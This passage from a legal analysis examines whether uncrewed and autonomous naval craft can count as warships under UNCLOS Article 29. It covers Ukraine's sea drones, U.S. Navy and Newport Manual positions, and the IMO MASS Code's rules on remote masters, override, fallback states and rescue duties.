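Schmitt and Goddard weaken the Article 36 argument for classifying uncrewed craft as weapons, because they would require a review of any uncrewed craft capable of an attack, whether or not it is also a ship. A review also does not replace the crew condition. Reviewers examine a design before the navy uses it, while discipline applies to people throughout a mission, including when something happens that the reviewers did not foresee.

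The classification affects whom an injured party would hold responsible. RSIS suggests that if an uncrewed craft registered as a ship broke the law, responsibility might lie with the state of registration, but if the craft were a weapon, the commanders who oversaw its deployment might be accountable. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in either case, but if the craft is a weapon, a victim first has to find out who launched it.

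### What the state gives up

*From technology to law* treats "warship" and "means of warfare" as mutually exclusive and as the only two choices, which makes failing the Article 29 test for warships seem more serious than it is. The paper itself concludes that an uncrewed craft can be a ship, and a ship that fails the warship test still has a right of innocent passage. The craft loses this right only if classifying it as a means of warfare also takes away its status as a ship, which would need a separate argument. Australia's naval classification manual provides another option by placing remote and autonomous systems under "naval vessels", a broader category than warships.

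An uncrewed craft could also have a warship's peacetime powers without being a warship, provided it is a ship. UNCLOS allows warships to seize pirate ships, board certain suspect ships on the high seas and pursue offenders out of coastal waters. Schmitt and Goddard note that other ships may do all of this if they are authorised and clearly marked as being on government service. Even if the craft is not a ship, it may keep its immunity as state property.

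If an uncrewed craft cannot be a warship, the main thing it loses is belligerent rights, such as the right to visit and search merchant ships. The practical loss is smaller, because someone has to board a merchant ship to search it and read its papers. *From technology to law* concedes that fully uncrewed craft could probably not carry out visit and search even if they had warship status.

A crewed warship can also use uncrewed craft to help exercise its own rights. It may send one to inspect the hull of a ship it has stopped, or post several along a blockade line to watch for ships trying to get through. Schmitt and Goddard compare this to launching an inflatable boat with a boarding party, where the warship is legally the one acting. But the warship must actually control the operation, which a frigate could do from a few miles away. A craft patrolling alone under orders from an office ashore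 would not qualify, because there is no warship whose right it could be helping to exercise.

The state would also lose a deterrent, because destroying the craft would not in itself count as an armed attack on the state. A navy may regret this, but others may welcome it, since a government has less legal ground for going to war over the loss of an uncrewed craft. The law of war would still apply to such clashes. According to Schmitt and Goddard, a state that uses an uncrewed craft for hostilities against another state starts an international armed conflict, even if the only target is another uncrewed craft.

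### Ukraine's Magura craft

Ukraine has used armed uncrewed craft more than any other state, and it has not claimed that they are warships. In October 2022, uncrewed craft reportedly damaged the Russian frigate Admiral Makarov and a minesweeper at Sevastopol. In 2024, Ukraine reportedly used Magura V5 craft to sink a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship. *The legality of the use of unmanned maritime systems under international law*, from the Center for Civil Liberties, describes how Russia moved most of its Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea and the Ukrainian coast, which allowed Ukraine to resume exports from Odesa.

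Ukrainian officials typically call the Magura a "naval drone", a "maritime strike drone" or a "weapon". *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine has classified the craft as warships or registered them as ships. The 2025 Newport Manual, which accepts uncrewed warships in principle, also treats the expendable, explosive-laden craft used in the war in Ukraine as weapons.

This practice is consistent with the narrow view but does little to prove it. Ukraine has not explained its choice of words in legal terms, and it loses very little by avoiding the word "warship", so its silence is poor evidence of what it believes the law to be. A craft on its way to ram an enemy ship does not need innocent passage, and Ukraine was already entitled to defend itself before Russia destroyed any of these craft.

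The campaign against tankers is a harder test. PAX's *The new tanker wars and risks to protected areas at sea* reports that by 22 July 2026 Ukraine said it had struck 183 Russia-linked vessels, more than 114 of them tankers, in an offensive with naval and aerial drones. A warship could order such a tanker to stop, inspect its cargo and, if the law allowed, take it into port, whereas a weapon can only hit the tanker or leave it alone. Whether a strike is lawful depends on the tanker and what it was doing, but a state that has to rely on uncrewed craft classed as weapons cannot legally use them for the less destructive option.

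### A weapon that patrols for months

The weapon label fits a boat that blows up with its target, but it fits a craft meant to come back much less well. Media reports in 2025 credited the Magura V5 with shooting down a Russian helicopter and the newer V7 with shooting down a fighter jet. The V5 works like a torpedo when it rams a ship, but it does a patrol boat's job when it fires at a helicopter.

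The Sea Hunter, an American craft designed to follow submarines, is even less like a torpedo. Schmitt and Goddard describe it as a 40-metre trimaran that cost $23 million, obeys the rules of safe navigation and can operate for three months at a time under human supervision. It might carry torpedoes, but under the plans at the time, only a human could order it to launch them. It can patrol an ocean, give way to other ships and perhaps launch weapons, so most people would call it a ship rather than a weapon.

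The one-hour rule is also awkward for such a craft. Radio works badly underwater, and some submersibles surface only occasionally to report. If planned silence counts as lost contact, an armed submersible of this kind would have to disable itself on almost every dive. An enemy could also disable a whole squadron by jamming its radio link for an hour. A mine that cannot explode is harmless, but a 40-metre hull with its engines and lights off endangers nearby ships. A workable version of the rule would probably lock the weapons and leave the steering on.

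Either classification of a long-range armed craft therefore creates a problem for the narrow view. If it is classified as a weapon, the craft may take part in an attack but has no right to pass through a foreign territorial sea. If it is classified as a ship but not a warship, it has the right of passage, but only warships may exercise belligerent rights, and Schmitt and Goddard consider the use of force against the enemy the most important of these. They seem to leave room for a navy to use a craft as a weapon even if it is also a ship. If that is right, a craft could be both, and it could fail Article 29 without becoming the legal equivalent of a mine.

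## The case that an uncrewed craft can be a warship

The United States accepts that a warship must have a crew but holds that the crew can work remotely. The U.S. Navy's *Commander's Handbook*, whose March 2022 edition still appears to be current, repeats the conditions of Article 29 almost word for word, then adds that warships "may be remotely commanded, crewed, and operated". The Navy can therefore designate an uncrewed craft as a USS (United States Ship), its term for a commissioned warship, if the craft has a commissioned officer in command and a disciplined crew, "by remote or other means".

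In the 2017 edition, the Navy called these craft only "sovereign immune craft". Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo of the U.S. Naval War College explain the change in *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), written for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. They write that before an uncrewed craft takes part in hostilities, the Navy must either designate it as a warship or launch it from one, so that it acts as an extension of that ship. The Chief of Naval Operations, who heads the service, makes the designation.

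On this account, a craft could meet every condition in Article 29 and still not be a warship because nobody has designated it. Article 29 does not mention designation, but requiring it makes it harder for a navy to claim after an incident that the craft had been a warship all along, because there must be a decision with a date and a responsible official. Designation helps a foreign captain much less, unless the navy publishes the decision.

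### The argument from purpose

In the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, makes the main legal argument that an uncrewed craft can be a warship. The conditions for warship status come from the effort to end privateering, so he thinks they emphasize military discipline rather than where the sailors are. Takeo Imura, a legal adviser to Japan's navy, reads the crew condition the same way in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships*. He accepts that a warship needs some form of human control but doesn't think it needs people on deck.

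Two U.S. Navy lawyers, Lena Whitehead and Aaron Waldo, link the conditions for warship status to the protection of neutral shipping in the Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* (2024). Marks, a commissioned officer and a disciplined crew assured a neutral captain that a state had authorised the vessel stopping his ship and controlled what it did. A naval team ashore can still supply that control unless the radio link fails, so that risk is a reason to examine the link's reliability rather than to rule out every remote crew.

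Heintschel von Heinegg overstates his case. He writes that the definition of a warship does not require a ship to be manned, although "manned by a crew" is one of its conditions. The handbook's approach is safer because it keeps the condition and allows people ashore to meet it.

However, the handbook's section on fighting at sea refers to "warships, manned or unmanned". If a remote crew makes a ship "manned" for the purposes of Article 29, it is odd to call the same ship "unmanned" half a page later. The handbook seems to use the word in its everyday sense except where the treaty required something else. Lawyers can give an ordinary word in a treaty a special meaning, but the Vienna Convention requires them to show that the parties intended it. The Navy's own usage therefore supports the narrow view.

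### The comparison with aircraft

The handbook defines military aircraft more broadly. The armed forces must operate the aircraft, it must bear military markings, and a member of those forces must command it. A crew under military discipline must also have "controlled, manned, or preprogrammed" it, so a crew could meet this requirement by loading a flight plan before take-off and never touching the controls again. The Navy considers all uncrewed aircraft operated by the Department of Defense to be military aircraft, with the same navigational rights as aircraft with a pilot aboard.

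Nobody seems to think that a military drone is outside state control because it has no pilot aboard. A supporter of uncrewed warships can fairly ask why an uncrewed patrol boat should be treated differently, when it may belong to the same navy as the drone and take orders from the same building.

The comparison with military aircraft is good evidence of Article 29's purpose but poor evidence of what its text means. No treaty in force defines a military aircraft as precisely as Article 29 defines a warship, so the people who write military manuals have been free to add "controlled" and "preprogrammed" to "manned", the only one of the three words that Article 29 uses. The aircraft definition lists "manned" as an alternative to the other two, which suggests that military lawyers distinguish between sitting in a craft and controlling it from elsewhere. Anyone who reads all three words into Article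 29 is probably updating the treaty, even if the update is sensible.

### Who may do the fighting

The handbook takes a broad view of warships, but it says states must ensure that lawful combatants exercise belligerent rights on their behalf. Military commanders and personnel must therefore direct and carry out any such act "from any platform, manned or unmanned and however classified".

This rule is about who is in charge, and it applies however the law classifies the craft, even if the craft is designated a USS or called a weapon. A warship can keep its status with civilians in its crew, so a contractor could presumably maintain an uncrewed warship's software, or even steer it across an empty ocean. But the contractor could not order it to fire or decide to capture a merchant ship.

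The rule's requirements are less clear when software chooses the moment to fire. Parmley and Pedrozo cite a Department of Defense policy that designers of autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The most plausible reading is that a member of the armed forces must authorise the attack and set its limits, but need not press a button for each shot.

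Whitehead and Waldo argue that the warship definition was shorthand for the ways a state could meet its obligations with 19th-century technology, and was never a separate legal requirement for fighting at sea. They find no treaty or clear custom that allows only warships to attack the enemy.

Their example is a missile in a container on the deck of a naval auxiliary, a support ship with a civilian master and crew. If military personnel elsewhere control the launch, the civilians aboard are only transporting a munition, which civilian mariners are already expected to do under the Geneva Conventions. By the same reasoning, a navy could fire from an uncrewed craft without deciding whether it is a warship.

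This contradicts Parmley and Pedrozo, who state that only warships may exercise belligerent rights in an international armed conflict. The handbook does not clearly resolve the disagreement. It provides that states may use warships for this purpose but does not add "only", and the words "however classified" suggest that its drafters had other platforms in mind. The American position is therefore less uniform than its critics sometimes assume.

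Whitehead and Waldo seem most persuasive about attacks on enemy forces. A frigate's crew gains nothing from knowing whether the craft that fired at them had a commissioned commander. Stopping a neutral merchant ship is different, because its master has to decide whether to obey and needs some sign that a government is giving the order. For that, they would rely on clear markings that show the craft is on government service. That may be enough, but it comes close to bringing back the part of Article 29 designed for neutral shipping.

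### The Newport Manual

The second edition of *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2025), a guide by legal experts for naval commanders, supports the American reading and extends it. *From technology to law* quotes a passage from the manual that accepts both autonomous warships and warships that personnel command and operate remotely from shore or another vessel. James Kraska, one of the manual's editors, writes in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that the manual also clarifies that a vessel that "operates independently of human decision-making" may still have an officer in command and a crew, who may be on another ship or ashore.

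Imura disagrees. He accepts warship status for a craft that a person steers, or supervises with a power of veto, but not for a fully autonomous one. He argues that a commander has to be aware of the operations he or she commands, and that a craft that needs nobody after launch may have no crew in any meaningful sense. The Newport editors are right that a commander need not make every decision, since captains delegate all the time. But it is hard to say that a crew mans a vessel if its only task is to launch it, so Imura's distinction fits the wording of Article 29 better.

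The manual's editors present it as a statement of current law, not of what the law should become. Nine authors working in six countries wrote the first edition in 2023, and about forty people attended a workshop on it in May 2024. The Japanese and South Korean naval staff colleges have had the manual translated. Another editor writes in *David Letts on the “Updated Newport Manual”* (2025) that the team will amend it if the law or state practice changes significantly.

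The manual does not independently confirm the handbook, however. The Stockton Center for International Law at the U.S. Naval War College published the manual and also reviews the handbook, and Pedrozo worked on both. Kraska describes one of the manual's aims as "synchronizing legal policy" among the United States and its allies, which is different from finding out what the law is.

Specialists also appear to disagree. Some of the people who wrote the Newport Manual had been in a larger group revising the San Remo Manual, a 1994 guide to the same subject, and left because they found the work slow and the scope for changes too limited. According to Heintschel von Heinegg, one of those who left, many in the San Remo group opposed classifying certain uncrewed craft as warships. The Newport Manual may therefore show more agreement on this point than exists in the profession, because some of those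 who wanted to go further left to write it.

### Explosive boats

The Newport editors make an exception for the explosive boats used in the war in Ukraine. They class these boats as weapons and describe them as remotely controlled, explosive-laden and expendable. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 mentions none of these features, and that the manual does not make clear whether the classification is based on them.

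The objection is sound. A ship that a navy uses up in a single attack can still be a warship. In 1942 the Royal Navy packed the destroyer HMS Campbeltown with explosives and rammed it into the dock gates at St Nazaire, where it later blew up. Campbeltown was explosive-laden and expendable, but it was still a warship with a captain and a naval crew. Remote control cannot disqualify a craft either, because the manual allows it for other craft.

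The editors could have made a better argument for the same result. They note that neither Russia nor Ukraine has said whether it considers its boats vessels, weapons or both. If a state has never named a commander for a boat, put national marks on it or called it a warship, other states have no reason under Article 29 to call it one. This argument relies on the treaty's conditions, and it allows that a navy could designate a similar boat as a warship in future.

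The choice of test matters for craft with more than one use. Suppose a navy owns twenty identical boats, uses nineteen to watch shipping and loads one with explosives. Under an expendability test, the loaded boat's status changes when a commander assigns it a mission that will destroy it. Under a test based on command, crew, marks and designation, all twenty would have the same status until the navy changed one of those facts.

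### Other navies and the critics

The Australian Department of Defence uses its "naval vessel" category to set design requirements, so the category doesn't offer a middle way. *Division 5 Section 0 Chapter 01 General Requirements Part 1* (2024) applies to naval vessels that can operate remotely or autonomously "without crew members onboard". It also covers tethered craft, which most lawyers would probably treat as a ship's equipment.

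The rules therefore show that Australia is willing to call a crewless craft a vessel, at least for engineering purposes. They do not show that Australia denies such craft warship status, since a warship is also a naval vessel. The Australian category is therefore compatible with the American one, although *From technology to law* contrasts them.

Mark Valencia, a maritime policy analyst, objects in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* (2022) that the United States refuses to join UNCLOS but interprets its terms to its own advantage. He writes that calling a drone a warship does not necessarily make it one. He wants the United States to negotiate the rules with Russia and China, and warns that it may regret its interpretation when another navy relies on it.

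Some of his legal argument is weak. He relies on the collision regulations' definition of a vessel, which depends on transport, and assumes that what is transported must be people. He also attributes to the handbook a sentence from Parmley and Pedrozo's explanation of it. The handbook does more than attach a label, because it still requires a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew.

His point about UNCLOS is stronger. Later practice counts most when it shows that a treaty's parties agree, and the United States is not a party to UNCLOS. An American manual therefore cannot by itself show what the parties have agreed "manned" means. American practice still counts towards customary law, and it bears on the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which the United States did join and which defines a warship in almost the same way.

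A Beijing think tank published Valencia's article, and he is an adjunct scholar at a Chinese research institute. His view is close to China's 2016 description of the American glider as a "device", but it is his own opinion, not a Chinese government position. China does not appear to have declared whether an uncrewed craft can be a warship. It has a reason to leave the question open, because its forces also use uncrewed craft and a narrow definition would restrict Chinese patrols elsewhere as well as American patrols near China's coast.

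### Naval practice in 2026

The United States first used uncrewed boats in combat on 12 July 2026. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that three Corsair craft hit a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran. A Corsair is 24 feet long, can carry 1,000 pounds and has a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles. The manufacturer also offers it for surveillance and logistics, so the problem of one design with several uses already exists.

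U.S. Central Command called the 24-foot boats "sea drones", a term with no legal meaning. The strike does little to settle whether they were warships, because the United States could defend using them on almost any theory. If they were weapons, the state was exercising its own right to attack. If they set out from a warship, Parmley and Pedrozo would treat them as an extension of it. Whitehead and Waldo would ask only whether military personnel controlled the attack. The United States therefore had no need to claim that the boats were warships, and there is no public sign that it did.

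The Seahawk, a medium-sized trimaran that the Navy received in 2021, is a better test. It is unarmed and equipped mainly for surveillance and tracking submarines. In October 2026 it sailed with the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. According to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026), no carrier group had previously deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on a ship.

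A craft of that size cannot fit on a warship and has to sail from port by itself, so it is hard to describe it legally as something a warship launched. The acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, welcomed the deployment and asked his audience to imagine "having more guns out there", but the Navy has not disclosed whether the Seahawk carried any. If it did, and if Parmley and Pedrozo are right, the Navy would probably have had to designate it as a warship before it could fight independently.

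The Navy has built much of the command structure that such a designation would need. On 14 April 2026 it transferred the Seahawk from experimental work to the operational fleet (Eshleman, 2026, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*). On 29 May Lieutenant Cyrus Eradi took command of a California-based division of uncrewed vessels, under the squadron's commander. *Unmanned Surface Vessel Division 12 Holds Assumption of Command Ceremony* (Davidson, 2026) describes the post as an early command for surface warfare officers.

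Article 29 requires an officer in command of the ship, but it does not require a different officer for each ship. A lieutenant could satisfy it while commanding several craft, as long as he or she actually commands each one. Outsiders would find it harder to know whom to ask for, because the division and the squadron each have a commander and neither unit is named after a vessel.

No navy appears to have commissioned an uncrewed craft as a warship, which would mean formally bringing it into naval service under a commanding officer. Some navies do not publish their registers, so one may have done so quietly. The United States takes the broadest legal view but has apparently not yet used the power it claims to commission such a craft. Its Navy transferred the Seahawk to the fleet without commissioning it, still calls it a prototype, and does not use the prefix USS for it.

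The American case therefore has a clear statement of law but very little practice behind it. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*, reports that the Navy ordered thirty medium-sized uncrewed vessels in September 2026. The Navy will have to decide the legal status of each one, so there may soon be more practice to draw on.

### What would settle the dispute

Amending Article 29 would be the cleanest solution, but it is probably the least likely. UNCLOS has about 170 parties, and under its simplified amendment procedure a single objection within twelve months defeats a proposal. The United States is not a party, so it could not propose a change. States with few uncrewed craft would also have little reason to give the large navies what they want without asking for something in return.

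A tribunal could decide whether an uncrewed craft can be a warship if a coastal state seized one and the flag state claimed a warship's immunity. UNCLOS lets parties exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, and China has done so. But in 2019 ITLOS ordered Russia to release three Ukrainian naval vessels despite such an exclusion, after provisionally finding that the dispute concerned law enforcement. A tribunal that heard the case might still avoid deciding what "manned" means by ordering the craft's return because it was on government service.

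Declared positions would help more, particularly from states outside the American alliance system that gave legal reasons. Statements a government made against its own interest would be the most informative. If a coastal state accepted that a rival's uncrewed warship had a right of passage through its territorial sea, that would be much better evidence than another naval power announcing that its own craft qualify as warships. If the coastal state refused passage because nobody was aboard, that would be equally good evidence for the narrow view.

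Commissioning an uncrewed vessel is the most likely way to prompt such statements, because other states would then be responding to a named ship with an identifiable commanding officer rather than to a sentence in a manual. If the Navy commissioned one of its thirty new vessels and sent it through a foreign territorial sea, the coastal state would have to decide whether to protest and on what legal ground.

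## Command from a distance: what the responsible person must be able to do

If a commander can work from an office on another continent, the law also needs to define what that person must be able to do. Among lawyers who accept remote command, some think a state does enough by naming a person who will answer for the craft, while others think that person must also be able to see what the craft is doing and stop it.

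*The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024), written by two U.S. Navy lawyers in a personal capacity, comes close to the first view. It says that international law "cares primarily about whether someone can be held responsible". In their view, the master of a fully autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints. She is responsible however much she involves herself, so her level of involvement is a question of risk.

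Leite Neves da Luz, writing about merchant ships in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that "responsibility cannot be maintained by designation alone". He draws on the MASS Code, which is the first worldwide safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships and the most detailed statement so far of what governments expect from a master ashore.

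### How the MASS Code works

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) by resolution MSC.595(111). The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships, from 500 gross tonnage upwards according to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service.

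Every ship under the code should have a human master, however much of the work its software does. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. The master may work from a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship where people can control some or all of its functions. But if anyone is on board, the master should be too.

Before a container ship leaves port with nobody aboard and a master ashore, its operator must write down which functions software performs, which person or program supervises each one, and where those supervisors are. This must cover emergencies as well as normal sailing. The MASS Code defines an "agent" as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", so one program may supervise another. Software may draw up the voyage plan, but it should not use or change the plan without the master's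 approval.

At sea, the software may steer and avoid other ships by itself. The people responsible for the ship should have enough information and time to understand the situation before they take control. They also need an override that is easy to use, works immediately and does not depend on the system it overrides. If the ship can no longer operate within its approved limits, for instance because the radio link has failed, it should enter a fallback state, which is a planned safe condition. This might involve dropping anchor.

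When the master's shift ends, the next master needs time to become familiar with the ship and its situation before taking over. Only one place should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on board and ashore should show which one has control.

The ship's systems should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both the remote operators' actions and the software's decisions. Investigators can ask for this data. Thirty days should be enough after a collision that everyone notices, but if a fisherman finds his nets cut five weeks after the ship passed, the data may already have been deleted.

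The MASS Code is also relevant to the dispute over whether a warship "manned by a crew" needs people aboard. IMO calls for every ship under the code to be "appropriately manned" and lets remote operators count towards the number of people required, which supports the view that people ashore can man a ship. But the code uses "crew" only for people on board and "remote operators" for the others, which supports the opposing view.

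The code makes the master "responsible" in the sense of having to operate the ship safely. As Leite Neves da Luz explains, it does not settle civil or criminal liability, the international responsibility of states, or whose conduct the software's actions legally count as. If the container ship hits a pier, the code should help an investigator find out who was master and what that person could see, but other law determines whether the owner, the master or the software supplier pays.

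Even the division of operational responsibility between ship, master and remote centre is unsettled in practice. Kasimatis lists it among the open questions in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, written for DNV, a classification society (a private body that inspects and certifies ships). Flag states and classification societies will continue to approve projects case by case.

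### A master who cannot act

Discussions of autonomous machines often mention a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody can properly answer for it. Leite Neves da Luz thinks the more precise danger for ships is a capability gap, in which someone is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means to do the job.

A ship travelling at 15 knots covers a nautical mile in four minutes. Suppose its software alerts the master to an unlit fishing boat one nautical mile ahead. If the master needs three minutes to work out what the camera shows, only one minute is left to turn the ship. The master has full legal authority throughout but may still be unable to prevent a collision.

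More information alone would not fix this. Leite Neves da Luz also looks at whether the master has time to use it, whether everyone knows who may give orders, and whether the records show afterwards that intervention was realistically possible. The records protect the master as well as the victim. Without them, an investigator might blame the master for failing to act on an alert that arrived ten seconds before the collision.

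Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, objects that the code seems to contradict itself because it defines an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention, yet requires human oversight and control. Friedman worked from an advanced draft, but the adopted text keeps both provisions.

A system can work without intervention while somebody remains able to intervene, as a lift works without an operator but still has an emergency stop. Autonomy and human command therefore conflict less than they seem to. The greater difficulty is keeping people ready to intervene. Under the MASS Code, the people in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" from the software. If they have to watch closely enough to do that, the software saves them little attention, but they may not be ready when it fails if they stop watching.

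The two views of command are easier to reconcile if we separate who is in charge of the craft from who answers for it. Naming someone is a good way to settle who answers for it. Cheema and Sarandinaki make a strong case that a state should not escape blame by showing that nobody was watching the screen. They also accept that whether a remote operator can command as fully as a captain aboard is a separate question. But naming someone cannot be enough for command, because a state could then appoint a retired captain who never enters the control room, and who would legally be the ship's master without directing it.

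UNCLOS supports the more demanding view, at least for merchant ships. Article 94 requires a flag state to exercise its jurisdiction and control "effectively", which is hard to reconcile with a master who cannot influence the ship. The code is voluntary, so it cannot by itself turn that general duty into a binding list of equipment and procedures. Leite Neves da Luz instead treats the code as a common framework for checking whether a master ashore still has real control.

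### The duty to rescue

Article 98 of UNCLOS is a hard test for remote command. Every flag state must require the masters of its ships to help people in danger at sea. A master who learns that people are in distress must go to them as fast as possible, where this can reasonably be expected. Unlike the wartime duty to collect survivors, Article 98 concerns the individual master who learns of the distress.

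Suppose a master ashore hears that a fishing boat has capsized ten miles from an uncrewed cargo ship, leaving six people in the water. Sending the ship there is easier than carrying out the rescue. The master has to find the people among the waves by camera, bring a large hull close without running them down, and get them out with nobody aboard to throw a rope. They may be too cold and exhausted to climb a ladder. Any who do get aboard will need shelter, possibly on a ship built without cabins.

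The MASS Code calls for a rescue plan specific to each ship. Any rescue equipment on board should work safely without a crew, and survivors should have a safe place to stay and a way to talk to the remote operations centre. Leite Neves da Luz points out that lacking these capabilities could become a problem under the law of the sea itself. Formally appointing a responsible person does not satisfy the duty to assist if the ship and the centre cannot carry out a rescue.

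The code does not specify what rescue equipment a ship must carry, and its rescue chapter is in a part that a flag state may agree to waive, depending on how the ship will operate. Article 98 would still apply after a waiver, but it requires only what is reasonable, so an owner might try to reduce the duty by building a ship that can do very little. A flag state that had approved the design could not easily use the ship's limitations as an excuse.

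Two of the code's rules also conflict. Under one, the master should be on board if anyone else is. Read literally, this would require the master to join the ship as soon as it picked up a survivor. The drafters presumably did not intend that, since the other rule provides for survivors to talk to the centre, but the text contains no exception.

A ship that cannot lift anyone out of the water may still help by passing on the distress call, sheltering people from the wind and keeping a light on them until a lifeboat arrives. Whether that is enough depends on what the master could reasonably have done, and so partly on decisions the ship's designers made years earlier.

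### One master, twelve craft

Much of the commercial appeal of remote operation is presumably that a few people can run many ships, but the capability gap can grow quickly as a centre adds ships. In an invented example, one master is responsible for 12 craft, each craft produces two alerts an hour, and each alert takes four minutes to understand and resolve. That makes 24 alerts and 96 minutes of work every hour. The master can resolve only 15 alerts an hour, so 36 are still waiting after a four-hour watch.

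Seven craft would produce 56 minutes of work an hour, which seems just about manageable if alerts arrive at even intervals, but they do not. If they arrive at random and the master takes them in order, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the master starts on an alert.

| Craft per master | Work per hour | Average wait before the master starts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
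| 6 | 48 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 7 | 56 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 12 | 96 minutes | Keeps growing |

A ship travelling at 15 knots covers seven miles in 28 minutes. Sorting the alerts by urgency would put a collision warning ahead of a faulty pump, but it would not help when two urgent alerts arrive at the same moment. A storm or a satellite failure could easily affect several ships at once.

The MASS Code limits each ship to one master at a time, but it sets no maximum number of ships for each master. According to Cheema and Sarandinaki, an IMO working group suggested in 2023 that one master could be responsible for several uncrewed vessels at once. The adopted text does not explicitly allow this, but it does not forbid it either.

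The code does set planning requirements. A centre that operates several ships should have a separate document for each one, setting the minimum number of people needed to run it safely. It should also have an overall plan for keeping watch, approved by every flag state that issued one of those documents. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state may need to review its original assumptions. The written division of tasks should allow the flag state to assess each operator's workload.

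The centre's displays should sort alerts by ship and let staff pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. In the example, a second operator could take six of the twelve ships, leaving each person with 48 minutes of work an hour. The master would remain responsible for all twelve, including those whose alerts someone else was handling.

When an emergency alarm sounds on one ship, the master and dedicated operators should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over. The other eleven ships still need a master. The code's handover rules require that a colleague taking them over have enough time to become familiar with each one, which an emergency may not allow. To follow both rules, a centre would probably need a spare master who already knew the ships.

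A flag state could test this before approving a centre, which would reveal more than a staffing chart. It could simulate a busy night, with several alerts at once and one ship on fire, and measure how long staff take to respond to each alert.

### The timetable to a binding code

IMO plans an "experience-building phase" to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary code. Leite Neves da Luz wants governments to do more than count voyages without accidents. He recommends studying handovers between centres, weak radio links, competing alerts from several ships, and attempts to override the software under time pressure. Governments should also study software updates that change which tasks people perform. Near misses and failed interventions may be the most useful evidence, because they show where a master's authority stopped working.

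The rules for this phase do not exist yet. IMO members are due to take up the work at the meeting listed in *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026), which has not taken place as of early December. The US Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise the framework at this session, but IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) lists only the re-establishment of a working group to develop one.

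Work on a mandatory code should follow in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, flag states can approve remote masters under the voluntary code, but the code does not require them all to apply the same standards.

### Shared control of a naval craft

Navies face the same problem with more people involved, although the MASS Code does not apply to them. In late 2023 the U.S. Navy sent the uncrewed prototypes Ranger, Mariner, Sea Hunter and Seahawk across the western Pacific. Cheema and Sarandinaki describe how the Navy tested control from a centre in California and from another ship in the region. Ranger and Mariner reportedly also had civilian master mariners on the bridge. Their crews were to "observe, but not interfere unless absolutely necessary".

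News reports also described a large red button that stopped the vessel and gave manual control to the person aboard within seconds. Cheema and Sarandinaki think it is harder to argue that the officer ashore has full control if the civilian aboard can stop the vessel at any moment. This matters because a naval vessel with a civilian master is normally an auxiliary, not a warship.

Who is in command should depend on whether the civilian has to obey the remote officer, not on the button alone. An engineer on a crewed warship may be able to shut down the engines without being the captain. Orders to observe and not interfere suggest that the civilian is a subordinate with an emergency power. But if he may use the button whenever he disagrees with the officer, the officer's command depends on the civilian's consent.

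Programmers may write the rules for choosing a course months before the voyage, and those rules could shape the craft's behaviour more than anything the officer does on the day. Cheema and Sarandinaki trace responsibility to the people who decided to build the craft, set its limits and launch it for a purpose. But they also conclude that the remote operator is responsible, however weak her control.

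Those two claims fit together only if "responsible" has two meanings. Other states need one officer who answers for the craft as a whole, while an accident inquiry has to consider everyone who contributed, including a programmer who set the wrong limit. Blaming only the officer would leave the faulty software in every other craft of the same design.

In November 2026, after the Seahawk's deployment with a carrier group, the defence news publisher Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the separate problem of what happens to uncrewed craft if the ship controlling them is lost. When the captain of a crewed warship dies, the next officer aboard takes command, but an uncrewed craft has no officer aboard to do so.

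A navy can name a successor in advance, on another ship or ashore, but the successor also needs a working link, the right access codes and some idea of what the craft was doing when the controlling ship sank. The same attack might have destroyed the radio relay too, leaving the successor unable to control the craft.

A short interruption in control probably does not end a craft's status as a warship, just as a crewed ship would not lose its status in the minutes after its captain died. The craft's status is more doubtful if its commander permanently loses control, because Article 29 requires a ship to be "under the command" of an officer, and naming an officer in a service list does not give that officer contact with the craft. A sensible design would have the craft stop attacking and avoid other ships until a successor took control. Under the MASS Code, merchant ships that lose communication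 after a security incident should similarly enter a fallback state until somebody can restore a secure link.

### Could software be the commanding officer?

If the human commander may be out of reach for days, a government might prefer to make the software the commander. Current law rules this out, because Article 29 requires the commander to be a commissioned officer and only persons can be members of the armed forces.

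A government could pass a law commissioning a navigation program, give the program a name and add it to the list. Even if the government argued that it decides who receives its commissions, other states would not have to accept that the program's commission met the treaty's requirement. "Officer" ordinarily means a human being, and the program would still be beyond military discipline. A navy could delete or retrain it, but the threat of a court martial would give it no reason to refuse an unlawful order.

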